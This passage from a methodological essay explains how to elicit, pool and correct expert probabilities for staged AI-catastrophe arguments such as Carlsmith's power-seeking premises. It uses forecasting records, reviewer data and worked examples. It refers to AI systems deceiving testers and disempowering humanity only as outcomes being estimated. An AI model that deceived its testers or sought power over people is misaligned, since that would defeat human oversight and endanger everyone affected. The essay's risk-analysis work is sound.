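For AI, an analyst could use test results as seeds. The cyberattack panel, for example, disagreed about whether skill at hacking predicts skill at persuasion. The analyst could ask the experts to estimate the correlation between the two across the AI systems that companies release next year, then calculate it from the test results. It is much harder to think of data that would show how the difficulty of alignment varies with the quality of government.

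### Finding seed questions for AI catastrophe

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close they are to the subject of interest and by whether they concern the future or the past. The table gives possible examples for AI risk.

| | Future answer | Existing answer that the experts don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Most desirable: how often next year's leading AI systems deceive their testers | Acceptable: the same figure from a developer's unpublished tests |
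| Related subject | Acceptable: how many countries will regulate gene synthesis by 2028 | Last resort: how long regulators took to act after a little-known industrial accident |

Good seeds are easiest to find for the early stages. Test scores and computing costs bear on Carlsmith's premise 1, and company spending bears on premise 2. Safety tests give some evidence on premise 3. For premise 4, an analyst could ask about the cost of AI accidents, though ordinary accidents may be a poor guide to a trillion dollars of damage. For premise 5, the closest available seeds are perhaps questions about how quickly companies and governments contain smaller incidents. Premise 6 is partly a value judgement, and it is hard to think of a seed for it.

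Specialists may also know or look up the answers to questions about the past. Hemming and colleagues excluded 11 of their 20 participants from the scoring because those participants had looked at, or already knew, the source of at least one answer. Questions about the next year or two avoid this problem, but the analyst has to wait for the answers. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions. A panel that covers AI capabilities, security and government may need a separate set for each field.

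### Forecasters' record on AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, included some questions suitable for testing calibration. It asked 169 people 172 questions, ranging from near-term technology to the risk of human extinction by 2100. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, covers the 38 questions with known answers so far. It includes the probabilities that each group gave to four AI results that happened.

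| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results have a common cause, faster progress in AI than most people expected, so they are more like one large surprise than four separate ones. Multiplying the superforecasters' figures, which gives one chance in about 32,000 that all four would happen, therefore makes their forecasts look worse than they were. The specialists did better, though they also underestimated AI's abilities. Neither group underestimated technology in general. For example, the specialists' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million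 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A catastrophe model has the same difficulty, since a rule that predicts no catastrophe every year will have a perfect record until one happens.

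AI systems now forecast short-term events about as well as the best people. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters still led in October 2025 on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems had probably caught up by July 2026. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26, which could easily be luck. Individually, four of the professionals still beat every AI system.

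An AI system can answer thousands of questions, so simulated experts, like those in the cyberattack model, are much easier to score than human ones, provided the answers weren't in their training data. But most questions that resolve soon enough to use are about the near future.

### Whether short-term skill carries over

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether people who were more accurate on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlation was close to zero for every risk it examined, so giving the more accurate people more weight would hardly change the group's estimates.

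Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term questions despite this result. Accurate forecasters might all be somewhat closer to the truth about 2100 even if they don't lean towards high or low estimates as a group, but nobody will know for decades. The 38 questions are also a rough measure of skill, and only some were about AI. More will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

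The skill may also fail to carry over because people may update much less on something they only suppose than on something they learn, as in the election experiment. An expert who is well calibrated about the world as it is may therefore still fail to imagine a world in which three stages of a catastrophe have already happened. Ordinary seed questions can't detect this, because they don't ask the expert to suppose anything.

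Conditional seed questions would be a better test. An analyst might ask how likely a country is to pass a new AI law within a year if an AI accident there causes a billion dollars of damage. The answer can be scored only if such an accident happens, so the analyst needs many questions whose conditions are fairly likely to be met.

Another check works even for distant outcomes, because only the condition has to come true. Suppose an expert gives a 5% chance of disempowerment by 2070, and 6% assuming that some government shuts down a leading AI system by 2028 after an accident. If the shutdown happens, the analyst asks for the probability again. An expert who had conditioned properly should give about 6%, apart from the effect of any other news. If the answer is 10%, the expert may have moved their estimate only a fifth as far when supposing the shutdown as when learning of it.

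A single gap between an expert's earlier and later answers could be due to other news, but over many conditions the gaps should average about zero. If the later answers consistently move further than the earlier ones, the expert's conditional probabilities for the stages have probably moved too little as well. Experts who remember their first answers may repeat them to look consistent, so it would help to ask about many events and mix in unrelated questions. An expert who passes could still have the wrong probabilities, since the check only compares the expert's answers with each other.

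## Combining a panel's answers

If ten experts each judge six stages, the analyst has 60 probabilities to combine. The analyst can average the ten answers at each stage and multiply the six averages, or multiply each expert's answers and average the ten totals. The two methods can give very different results.

### Multiply each expert's chain first

Suppose three experts judge a catastrophe with two stages, and each of them conditions the second stage on the first.

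| | Stage 1 | Stage 2, given stage 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Expert B | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Expert C | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Mean | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the two stage medians gives 25%, which isn't close to what anyone on the panel believes, because it combines B's answer for the first stage with C's for the second. The median of the experts' own products, 5%, is the middle expert's probability of the catastrophe. The mean of those products, 30%, is the right probability for someone who thinks that one of the three experts is right and has no idea which.

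The stage means also multiply to 25%. The missing five points are the covariance term again, because A is above average at both stages. An analyst who pools by stage can recover them by weighting each expert's stage 2 answer by the probability that expert gave to stage 1. The weights make sense because stage 1 happening would be evidence for A, who expected it, and against C, who didn't. With weights of 90, 50 and 10, the average for stage 2 is 60.7%, and 50% × 60.7% is 30%. Multiplying each expert's probabilities together before averaging gives the same answer with less work.

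### The pattern in the reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review Carlsmith's report and published their probabilities. The forum post *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) calculated the correlation between each pair of premises across about ten of these reviewers. Thirteen of the 15 correlations were positive. If each had been equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 13 would be positive about 0.4% of the time.

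The author put almost no trust in this figure. The 15 correlations come from the same few people, so they aren't independent. The author also left out one anonymous reviewer and had to divide up Soares's answers because they covered several premises at once. Finally, the author wondered whether the post would have included the calculation if it had shown the opposite.

Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a number for every premise. Their answers for premises 3 and 5 (the alignment problem and the disempowerment of humanity) have a correlation of 0.93, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). One of the nine, David Thorstad, gave 0.1% and 0.5%, and a single extreme pair can produce a high correlation. Without his answers the correlation is still 0.79, but with eight people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.96.

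Whatever causes the pattern, it affects the total:

| Nine reviewers, six premises | Pool each premise, then multiply | Multiply each chain, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Median | 9.6% | 3.5% |

Averaging premise by premise loses the information about who gave which answer. If you shuffled the nine answers to each premise among the reviewers at random, each premise's average would stay the same, but the average total would tend to fall from 11.2% to 5.6%. The actual average total is twice as high because a few reviewers gave high answers to nearly every premise.

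The product of the medians is too high here, but it can also be too low. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) notes that a panel of superforecasters gave medians for the premises that multiply to about 0.2%, while their median for the whole argument was 1%.

### Averages of small probabilities

After multiplying, the analyst has to choose a rule for pooling the totals, and the choice matters most when some of them are tiny. The nine reviewers' totals are 0.00002, 0.4, 0.5, 2.3, 3.5, 9, 11, 30 and 44%.

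| Pooling rule | All nine | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Median | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| Average of the log-odds | 1.3% | 5.2% |

To average log-odds, the analyst converts each probability to odds, takes their geometric mean and converts the result back to a probability. For 1% and 10%, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 30, which gives a pooled probability of 3.2%, compared with an ordinary average of 5.5%.

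Log-odds are a natural scale for evidence because, under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence adds an amount that depends only on its strength. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), if the experts started from the same prior, the average of their log-odds is the view of an imaginary expert whose evidence was of average strength. An expert who says one in a million may have found something the others missed. Averaging log-odds takes account of this, whereas an ordinary average barely distinguishes one in a million from one in a thousand. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) adds that the best rule for combining forecasts depends on how they will be scored, and that averaging log-odds fits the logarithmic score and has done very well on real forecasts.

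The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average. If one expert is right and you don't know which, the ordinary average is the correct probability. It also keeps the probabilities of separate outcomes consistent with their total. Say two experts agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and that it could come by either of two routes but not both. One splits the 10% into 1% and 9%, and the other into 9% and 1%. Averaging the log-odds gives each route 3.1%, so the two routes sum to about 6%, although both experts said 10%. The ordinary average gives 5% for each route and 10% in total.

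People replying to the post objected that averages of log-odds and medians consistently beat ordinary averages on Metaculus. One of them simulated experts who watch the same stream of evidence and stop at different times. Those who stop later have seen more and tend to give more extreme answers, so a rule that gives extreme answers more influence does better. Another gave the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and the tenth puts it at one in 10. The ordinary average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain.

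Averaging log-odds is particularly risky for staged models, though, because it gives the most influence to very small totals. Such totals may reflect strong evidence, but they can also come from poor conditioning or from cautious answers at many stages. Thorstad has arguments for his low figures and may be right. Still, he is only one of nine reviewers, and including him cuts the pooled figure from 5.2% to 1.3%. A single answer of 0% at any stage would cut it to zero.

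The ordinary average has the opposite weakness of depending heavily on the highest estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave the two highest, which account for almost three-quarters of the 11.2% average. Without them the average would be 3.9%.

A single careless or extreme expert has little effect on a median, so the median is a sensible choice when the analyst suspects typing errors or misread questions. But it ignores how far apart the experts are. If the four reviewers above the median had all said 90%, the median would still be 3.5%, and a government deciding how much to spend on prevention would probably want to know about those four answers.

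Performance weights would need seed questions, which the reviewers didn't answer. They would also be risky with totals this far apart. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023) report in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* that such methods often give all the weight to a single expert. Here, the combined total could be anywhere from 0.00002% to 44%, depending on which reviewer received the weight.

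Some analysts also extremize the pooled probability, meaning they move it closer to 0 or 100%, whichever is nearer. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites earlier work showing that ordinary averages tend not to be extreme enough. One reason is that each expert may have a different part of the evidence. If two experts start at 50% and independent evidence moves each of them to 25%, their combined evidence justifies 10%. But if independent evidence moves them both from 10% up to 25%, it justifies 50%, and extremizing would move the pooled 25% in the wrong direction. Extremizing is hard to justify for AI catastrophe because people don't agree on a starting point and the experts have read many of the same arguments.

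If the experts disagree mainly because they hold rival worldviews, the ordinary average of their totals is probably the best single figure. The analyst should report the median beside it, since a large gap between the two shows that a few experts' answers account for most of the average.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Averaging reduces the errors that experts make separately, but not the ones they share. Suppose each of J experts makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

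σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

For n experts with independent errors it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the panel:

n = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

Clemen and Winkler (1985) give this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and remark on how low the limits are.

| Correlation between experts' errors | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth |
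|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If each expert is typically wrong by 20 percentage points, the average of ten experts is typically wrong by about 6 points if their errors are independent, and by about 15 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. This correlation is between different experts' errors on the same question, whereas the reviewers' correlations were between the same people's answers to different questions. A panel can have either kind without the other.

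Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, describe the benefit of adding one more correlated expert as "usually very little". *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) averaged the predictions of groups of professional economic forecasters and found that larger groups were more accurate, but that each added person improved accuracy by much less than the one before. Shared error is common in expert panels too. Kevin Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined every study in the Delft database and found that correlations between experts were more prevalent than correlations within one expert's answers. In studies with such correlations, models that included them forecast better.

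An analyst can therefore gain more by recruiting from a second circle of experts than by adding more people from the first. Ten experts from one circle, with a correlation of 0.5, provide as much information as 1.8 independent experts. Five from that circle and five from another provide as much as 2.9, if the correlation is 0.5 within each circle and 0.1 between them. For AI catastrophe, the second circle might be economists or specialists in industrial accidents who haven't spent years discussing AI risk with members of the first.

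### Modelling shared error

Bayesian methods treat the experts' answers as data. The analyst starts with a prior probability for the event, specifies how experts' answers tend to scatter around the truth, and updates on the answers. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues propose a model for one-off events in which the scatter has two levels. Each group of like-minded experts has its own probability, which varies around the true one, and each expert's answer varies around the group's. Answers from the same group are therefore more strongly correlated than answers from different groups.

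One example of the model uses invented answers about whether a pump will fail in a flash flood. Eight experts give between 33% and 49%, and two others, who reason differently, give 9% and 11%. The plain average is 35%. The group averages are 41% and 10%, and weighting them equally would give about 26%. The model gives 30% because it gives the group of eight more weight than the group of two, but less than four times as much. A panel on AI could likewise group its members by the reasons they give, such as whether they expect sudden or gradual progress.

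The model assumes that the experts' answers centre on the true probability, so it can stop a large group from dominating the result but can't correct a mistake that every group makes. When there are few experts, the result also depends on the analyst's prior. Wilson and colleagues interpret the output as an estimate of what the wider population of experts believes, which is a more modest claim than an estimate of the truth.

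A related model for uncertain quantities was tested on the 45 Delft studies, without grouping the experts. It almost certainly has a better average logarithmic score than equal weights, but the estimated probability that it beats the classical model is only 66%. The version for events, which a staged model would need, has had no comparable test.

Estimating the correlations is difficult too. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* points out that estimates of skill and correlation contain errors, which can make an elaborate method less accurate than a simple average. Nobody has a record of experts' errors about AI catastrophes from which to estimate the correlations, but the analyst can choose a few plausible values, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and report how much each one widens the uncertainty around the pooled total.

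### What discussion does to shared error

Discussion can correct a mistake that one panel member notices, but it can also spread mistakes. The three most common formats differ mainly in how experts hear each other's views and who produces the final number.

In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, read each other's anonymized answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. The analyst then averages the final answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative expert to sway the rest. But the experts exchange only written notes, so two of them may not discover that they read a question differently.

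The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which SaferAI's team used for the cyberattack panel, adds a discussion between two rounds of private answers. Experts can question each other's reasons directly, and because their final answers are private, they don't have to defend a position in public or agree with the most outspoken person.

In the Sheffield method, the experts give one judgment as a group. A facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion. This gives the group a chance to discount shared sources, since such an observer might notice that six people are all relying on the same paper. But Wilson and colleagues warn that a few vocal experts may dominate, others may defer to rank, and the group may talk itself into agreement.

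The Sheffield method also has the problem of multiplying and pooling. If experts A, B and C negotiate one stage at a time, they may well settle on 50% for each, which gives the same 25% total that none of them believed. The facilitator should ask the group to agree on the total as well, and to revise the stages if their product doesn't match it.

All three formats usually begin by giving everyone the same file of evidence. This brings the less informed experts up to date, but it also makes the panel's answers more dependent on each other. Wilson and colleagues argue that it is then unreasonable to treat the answers as independent. If the answers move closer together in the second round, the panel may have corrected mistakes or come to share one. An analyst can't tell which from the numbers alone, so it is worth keeping the first-round answers and checking whose reasons changed people's minds.

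None of the formats helps with an assumption that the whole panel shares. If everyone assumes that governments would respond to a trillion dollars of damage, more rounds will only make the panel more confident. Someone outside the panel could read the written reasons and look for claims that appear in all of them.

### What to publish

If a study publishes only the pooled figure for each stage, readers cannot recompute the total. Medians of 50% for two stages could come from experts A, B and C, whose mean total is 30%, or from three people who all answered 50% for both stages, whose mean total is 25%.

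The analyst should therefore publish every expert's full chain, with the same label on all of that person's answers. The label can be a number if the experts want to remain anonymous. Readers also need the exact questions, the answers from each round and the rule used to pool them.

A report should show each expert's direct estimate of the total alongside the product of their stage probabilities. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 65%. He may have been counting routes outside the six premises, or he may not have trusted the product, since his review raised the multiple-stage problem. A reader who saw only one figure wouldn't know that the two differed. The superforecasters' survey asked whether their product differed from their direct estimate, and in which direction. Asking for the direct estimate itself would have been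 more useful, because the size of the difference matters too.

The written reasons help catch errors in the data. In the superforecasters' spreadsheet, Carlsmith found that one person had given two sets of forecasts, for two definitions of "strategic awareness", which were distorting the median. The data listed another person's answer to several questions as 0.01%, although the written review supported answers such as "less than 0.5%" or no answer. On a log-odds scale, the difference between 0.01% and 0.5% is larger than the difference between 10% and 80%, so mistakes like this can noticeably change a pooled total.

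## How much the corrections change the total

The forecasting firm Good Judgment asked superforecasters to judge Carlsmith's six premises, and in May 2023 their final medians were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40%. These multiply to 0.21%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%, almost five times as high. Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers Open Philanthropy recruited, gave six probabilities that multiply to 0.4%, and he later wrote that he would have predicted a total closer to a couple of percent. Nobody knows whether any of these four figures is right, but the published answers give some clues about the gaps.

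### Gaps between the product and the overall estimate

Rounding explains little of the gap between the 1% and the product of the superforecasters' six medians. If each median were really half a percentage point higher, the product would be 0.24%. The 1% could be a rounded 0.5%, but that is still about twice the product.

Pooling could explain the whole gap, because the product of this panel's stage medians has been both above and below its median total. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered on their own. The product of their stage medians was 0.9%, and their median total was 0.3%. They then discussed the questions as a team, and other superforecasters joined in. By May 2023, the product had fallen to 0.2% and the median total had risen to 1%. Carlsmith's spreadsheet gives only medians for the final round, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from pooling.

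The spreadsheet has no column for the replies to the survey's question about multiplied and direct estimates, but it lists an overall probability for each person, and 18 of the 21 gave a single number. For 13 of them, that number is the product of their six answers, apart from rounding. Of the other five, four gave a total above the product and one gave a total below it. The 13 may have thought about the total and agreed with the product, or they may simply have multiplied, in which case any failure to condition affects both figures.

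Two of these differences are very large. One forecaster gave 7, 5 and 6% for the last three premises. Multiplied with the earlier answers, these give a product of 0.007%, but the forecaster's total was 5%. Another gave 40, 15 and 10%, for a product of 0.4%, and a total of 15%. Both totals equal the forecaster's answer for premise 5. These forecasters may have given the probability that AI systems disempower humanity at all, instead of the probability that they do so after causing a trillion dollars of damage. If so, the first product is about 700 times too low and the second about 37 times too low.

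But two people can't move a median far. Poor conditioning could explain the panel's final gap only if many people's later answers were much too low. If only premise 5 changed, its probability would have to rise from 5% to 24% to bring the product up to 1%.

Garfinkel's gap can't come from pooling, because he is one person. Rounding can't fully explain it either, because even if he rounded every answer down to the nearest 5% by as much as possible, the product of his unrounded answers would be only about 0.6%. He is sympathetic to the idea that having so many stages pushed his total down, even if the argument really is a conjunction. Raising premises 3, 4 and 5 from 15, 50 and 30% to about 35, 70 and 50% would bring his total to 2%. These are large changes for someone who had thought carefully about each premise, so his estimate of a couple of percent may also have been a loose guess that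 overlooked how many things have to go wrong.

Some gaps exist because the overall estimate covers more than the stages do. Lifland's stage estimates multiply to 30%, but he put the chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way at 35–40%. Carlsmith would similarly add one or two percentage points to his 5% for routes outside his premises. Lifland also says in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's framing may bias estimates downwards.

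The superforecasters also answered a shorter set of questions. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it exists by then, loss of control will destroy humanity or drastically curtail its potential by 2200. The product is 2.4%, more than ten times the product for Carlsmith's premises. The later deadline probably explains some of the difference, and the broader definition of harm might too. But the panel also put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 80%, twice its figure for AGI. AGI and APS systems are defined differently, but Carlsmith wonders whether the definitions differ enough to justify that gap.

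### Recalibrating the stages

An analyst who has an expert's record on similar questions can recalibrate the expert's answers. If things the expert calls 70% likely happen 78% of the time, the analyst replaces 70% with 78%. Nobody has such a record for Carlsmith's premises, but we can calculate how much recalibration would change the total.

Lowering each of the first five premises by ten percentage points reduces his total from 5.1% to 1.8%, and raising each by ten points increases it to 12.0%. A ten-point change matters more when the starting probability is low. Raising a stage from 80% to 90% multiplies the total by 1.125, while raising one from 40% to 50% multiplies it by 1.25. Raising the superforecasters' premise 5 from 5% to 15% would triple their total.

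A correction in percentage points is crude, because it can push probabilities below zero or above 100%. Forecasters more often multiply the log-odds by a constant, k, which turns a probability p into

pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

A k above 1 moves every answer away from 50%, which corrects for an expert who is too cautious, while a k below 1 moves answers towards 50% to correct for overconfidence. The table applies a k of 1.5 and its reciprocal, about 0.67, to the stage probabilities.

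| Answers | Original product | Too cautious (k = 1.5) | Overconfident (k = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| Superforecasters' medians | 0.21% | 0.04% | 0.56% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 66% | 25% |

Carlsmith's total hardly moves because his answers lie on both sides of 50%. With a k of 1.5, his four higher answers rise, which alone would multiply the total by 1.41, but his two answers of 40% fall to 35%, which multiplies it by 0.78. The superforecasters' total falls so far mainly because their 5% for premise 5 drops to 1.2%. Their answers of 25% and 40% also fall. Kokotajlo's answers all rise because they are all above 50%.

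Correcting everyone for being too cautious therefore pushes their totals further apart. Kokotajlo's product is about 200 times the superforecasters' before the correction and about 1,800 times after it. Soares complains that people stay too close to the middle of the scale, but this implies that their totals are too low only if the correct answers are mostly above 50%.

The analyst also has to apply the correction to the answers the expert actually gave. Applying a k of 1.5 to Carlsmith's total, instead of to his stages, cuts the total from 5.1% to 1.2%. If the expert's record comes from judging single events, it supports correcting the stages but is weak evidence of how well the expert would judge a long conjunction directly.

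There is little evidence for choosing k. The superforecasters gave low probabilities to four AI results that then happened, which is a reason to think they were overconfident about AI. But those results concern capabilities, which bear mostly on premise 1, and the superforecasters already gave that premise 80%. Their total is low because of their answers about damage, disempowerment and whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, and no forecasting record covers those questions.

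### When a stage comes true

Events can change the total even if no one made a mistake. Once APS systems become possible and affordable, premise 1 is certain. Carlsmith gave it 65%, so his total rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. If there are also clearly strong incentives to build them, it rises to 9.9%. The superforecasters' product would rise only from 0.21% to 0.26%, since they already thought premise 1 likely.

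This calculation assumes that we learn only that premise 1 has come true. Carlsmith's later probabilities are averages over every way premise 1 might come true before 2070. If it comes true early, the other premises have more years left to come true. An expert should therefore answer the remaining questions again instead of dividing by 65%.

### "Dissolving" the risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, argues that staged estimates are too high because people ignore how uncertain each stage is. Its headline figure is 1.6%. The Future Fund, a grant-maker that ran the contest to test its own views, put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is built, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans.

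The author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to at least some degree. The author based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but assumed that someone builds AGI, set no deadline, and added a stage in which nobody deliberately directs it to do something catastrophic. The average answers to the six questions multiply to 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%. For the self-described experts, these figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The author considers the two sets of figures roughly consistent, though the direct estimates are higher, as the multiple-stage argument predicts.

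To include uncertainty, the author ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picks a respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions separately, then multiplies the six answers. The result might combine one person's view of incentives with another's view of alignment and a third's view of disempowerment. About half of the simulated totals are below 3%, and about 5% are 50% or higher. The 1.6% is the average of all 5,000 totals on the log-odds scale, and their ordinary average is 9.7%.

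The typical value is low because a single answer of 10% cuts the total to a tenth, and no answer can raise it. Suppose each of six stages is equally likely to get an answer of 10% or 90%. If the answers are independent, the ordinary average of the product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, which matches the essay's figure only by coincidence. But a typical run has three answers of each kind, and its product is 0.9³ × 0.1³, or 0.07%. The ordinary average is so much higher because one run in 64 has six answers of 90% and a total of 53%, and these rare runs supply more than half of the average.

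The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the galaxy has a million civilisations and a 50% chance that it has only ours. The average is about half a million, but it would not be surprising to find no others. The average is misleading here because the question is whether there are any aliens at all.

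Readers of the essay pointed out that this doesn't carry over to a quantity that is already a probability, which should be averaged in the ordinary way. If the essay's simulations represent worlds we might live in, the overall probability can't be 1.6%, because 5% of the simulated totals are at least 50%, and those alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points.

In one reader's example, you win a bet if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. Your probability of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 9%. If winning pays $80 and losing costs $20, the bet is worth $5 on average, but someone using 9% would expect to lose $11 and wrongly turn it down.

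Another objection, to mixing different people's answers at random, came from a reader who imagined one person giving 10% at all six stages and another giving 99%. Their totals are 0.0001% and 94%, an average of 47%. Drawing each stage from either person at random gives an average of only 2.6%, because nearly every run includes some answers of 10%. The author agreed that correlated answers were the essay's biggest weakness. The survey responses had more positive correlations than chance would produce, but the author thought they were too weak to overturn the conclusion.

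When another reader suggested a direct test, the author multiplied each respondent's own answers together and averaged the products. The table compares the results with the simulation's. Missing answers make the comparison slightly inexact.

| | Each person's own six answers | Answers mixed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 17.3% | 9.7% |
| Average of the log-odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers nearly halves the ordinary average, again because of covariance. Averaging log-odds instead cuts the average by a factor of six or more. So *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gets its low figure mostly from its choice of average, and only partly from treating the stages as independent.

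The figure also depends on a few extreme answers. The author had to change answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because 0% and 100% don't have finite log-odds. After a reader asked about outliers, the author dropped the lowest and highest tenths of the answers to each question, and the figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

The broader point is still useful. If a house has either a 1% or a 50% chance of fire each year, depending on which electrician wired it, the owner should find out who did the wiring instead of preparing for the average risk. But we can't infer from the spread of survey answers how much the risk differs between possible worlds. If everyone answers 50%, they might all think that the outcome depends on pure luck, or that alignment is equally likely to be nearly hopeless or nearly trivial. The survey results would be the same in both cases, but further research would be worth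 far more in the second.

### A network with a similar answer

Another essay written in response to the Future Fund's contest used a Bayesian network and thousands of simulated inputs. It gives a 1.68% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI by 2070, and 6.53% by 2100. The 1.68% isn't directly comparable with the survey's 1.6%, because the network allows for the possibility that nobody builds AGI by 2070, while the survey assumed that somebody does. If AGI exists by 2070, the network gives 5.3% by that year and 11.2% by 2100.

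The network's author argues that multiplying a chain of probabilities hides common causes and leads to overconfident predictions. In one example, AGI has a 30% chance of being feasible and, if feasible, an 80% chance of being built, so the total is 24%. Adding incentives as a second cause reduces the total to 17%, but only because the new inputs imply a lower chance that a feasible AGI is built. Incentives have a 60% chance of being strong, and a feasible AGI has a 90% chance of being built if they are and a 5% chance if they aren't, which averages to 56%. If the original 80% had been a correct average over both cases, adding incentives would have left the total at 24%.

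The same caution applies to the comparison with Carlsmith. The network's 1.68% and 5.3% imply roughly a 32% chance of AGI by 2070, about half of Carlsmith's 65% for APS systems. That gap accounts for about two-thirds of the difference, on a log scale, between the network's 1.68% and Carlsmith's 5.1%. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from disagreement about timelines or about which systems count, rather than from dependence.

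### The corrections side by side

The table lists these results alongside those derived earlier. The rows marked "read as unconditional" use Carlsmith's numbers in a way he didn't intend, so they show only how much dependence could change the total if an expert had failed to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages.

| Numbers used | Correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
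| Carlsmith | Link the uncertainty about premises 3 and 4 | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Carlsmith | Treat him as too cautious (k = 1.5) | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Carlsmith | Add routes outside the six premises | 5.1% | 6–7% |
| Carlsmith | Treat premise 1 as certain | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Carlsmith | Move the first five premises by ten points | 5.1% | 1.8% or 12.0% |
| Carlsmith, read as unconditional | Add alignment difficulty as a shared cause | 5.1% | 7.1% |
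| Carlsmith, read as unconditional | THERP rules, low to high dependence | 5.1% | 6.2–23% |
| Carlsmith, read as unconditional | Normal copula, correlation of 0.2 to 0.5 | 5.1% | 10–19% |
| Carlsmith, read as unconditional | Assume nothing about dependence | 5.1% | 0–40% |
| Two-world example | Condition on all the earlier stages | 4.7% | 26.6% |
| Nine reviewers, means | Multiply each chain before pooling | 5.6% | 11.2% |
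| Nine reviewers, medians | Multiply each chain before pooling | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| Nine reviewers' totals | Average the log-odds instead of the probabilities | 11.2% | 1.3% |
| Superforecasters | Use the overall estimate | 0.21% | 1% |
| Garfinkel | Use his rough overall guess | 0.4% | about 2% |
| Kokotajlo | Use the overall estimate | 44% | 65% |
| Survey of 42 people | Keep each person's answers together | 9.7% | 17.3% |
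| Survey of 42 people | Average the log-odds instead of the probabilities | 9.7% | 1.6% |

If Carlsmith conditioned as well as he intended, the corrections for dependence are small. Linking one pair of uncertain premises adds 0.2 points. If the experts failed to condition, dependence could plausibly double or quadruple the total. The largest reductions for whole panels come from averaging log-odds, which is a choice about how to combine estimates and doesn't correct anyone's beliefs.

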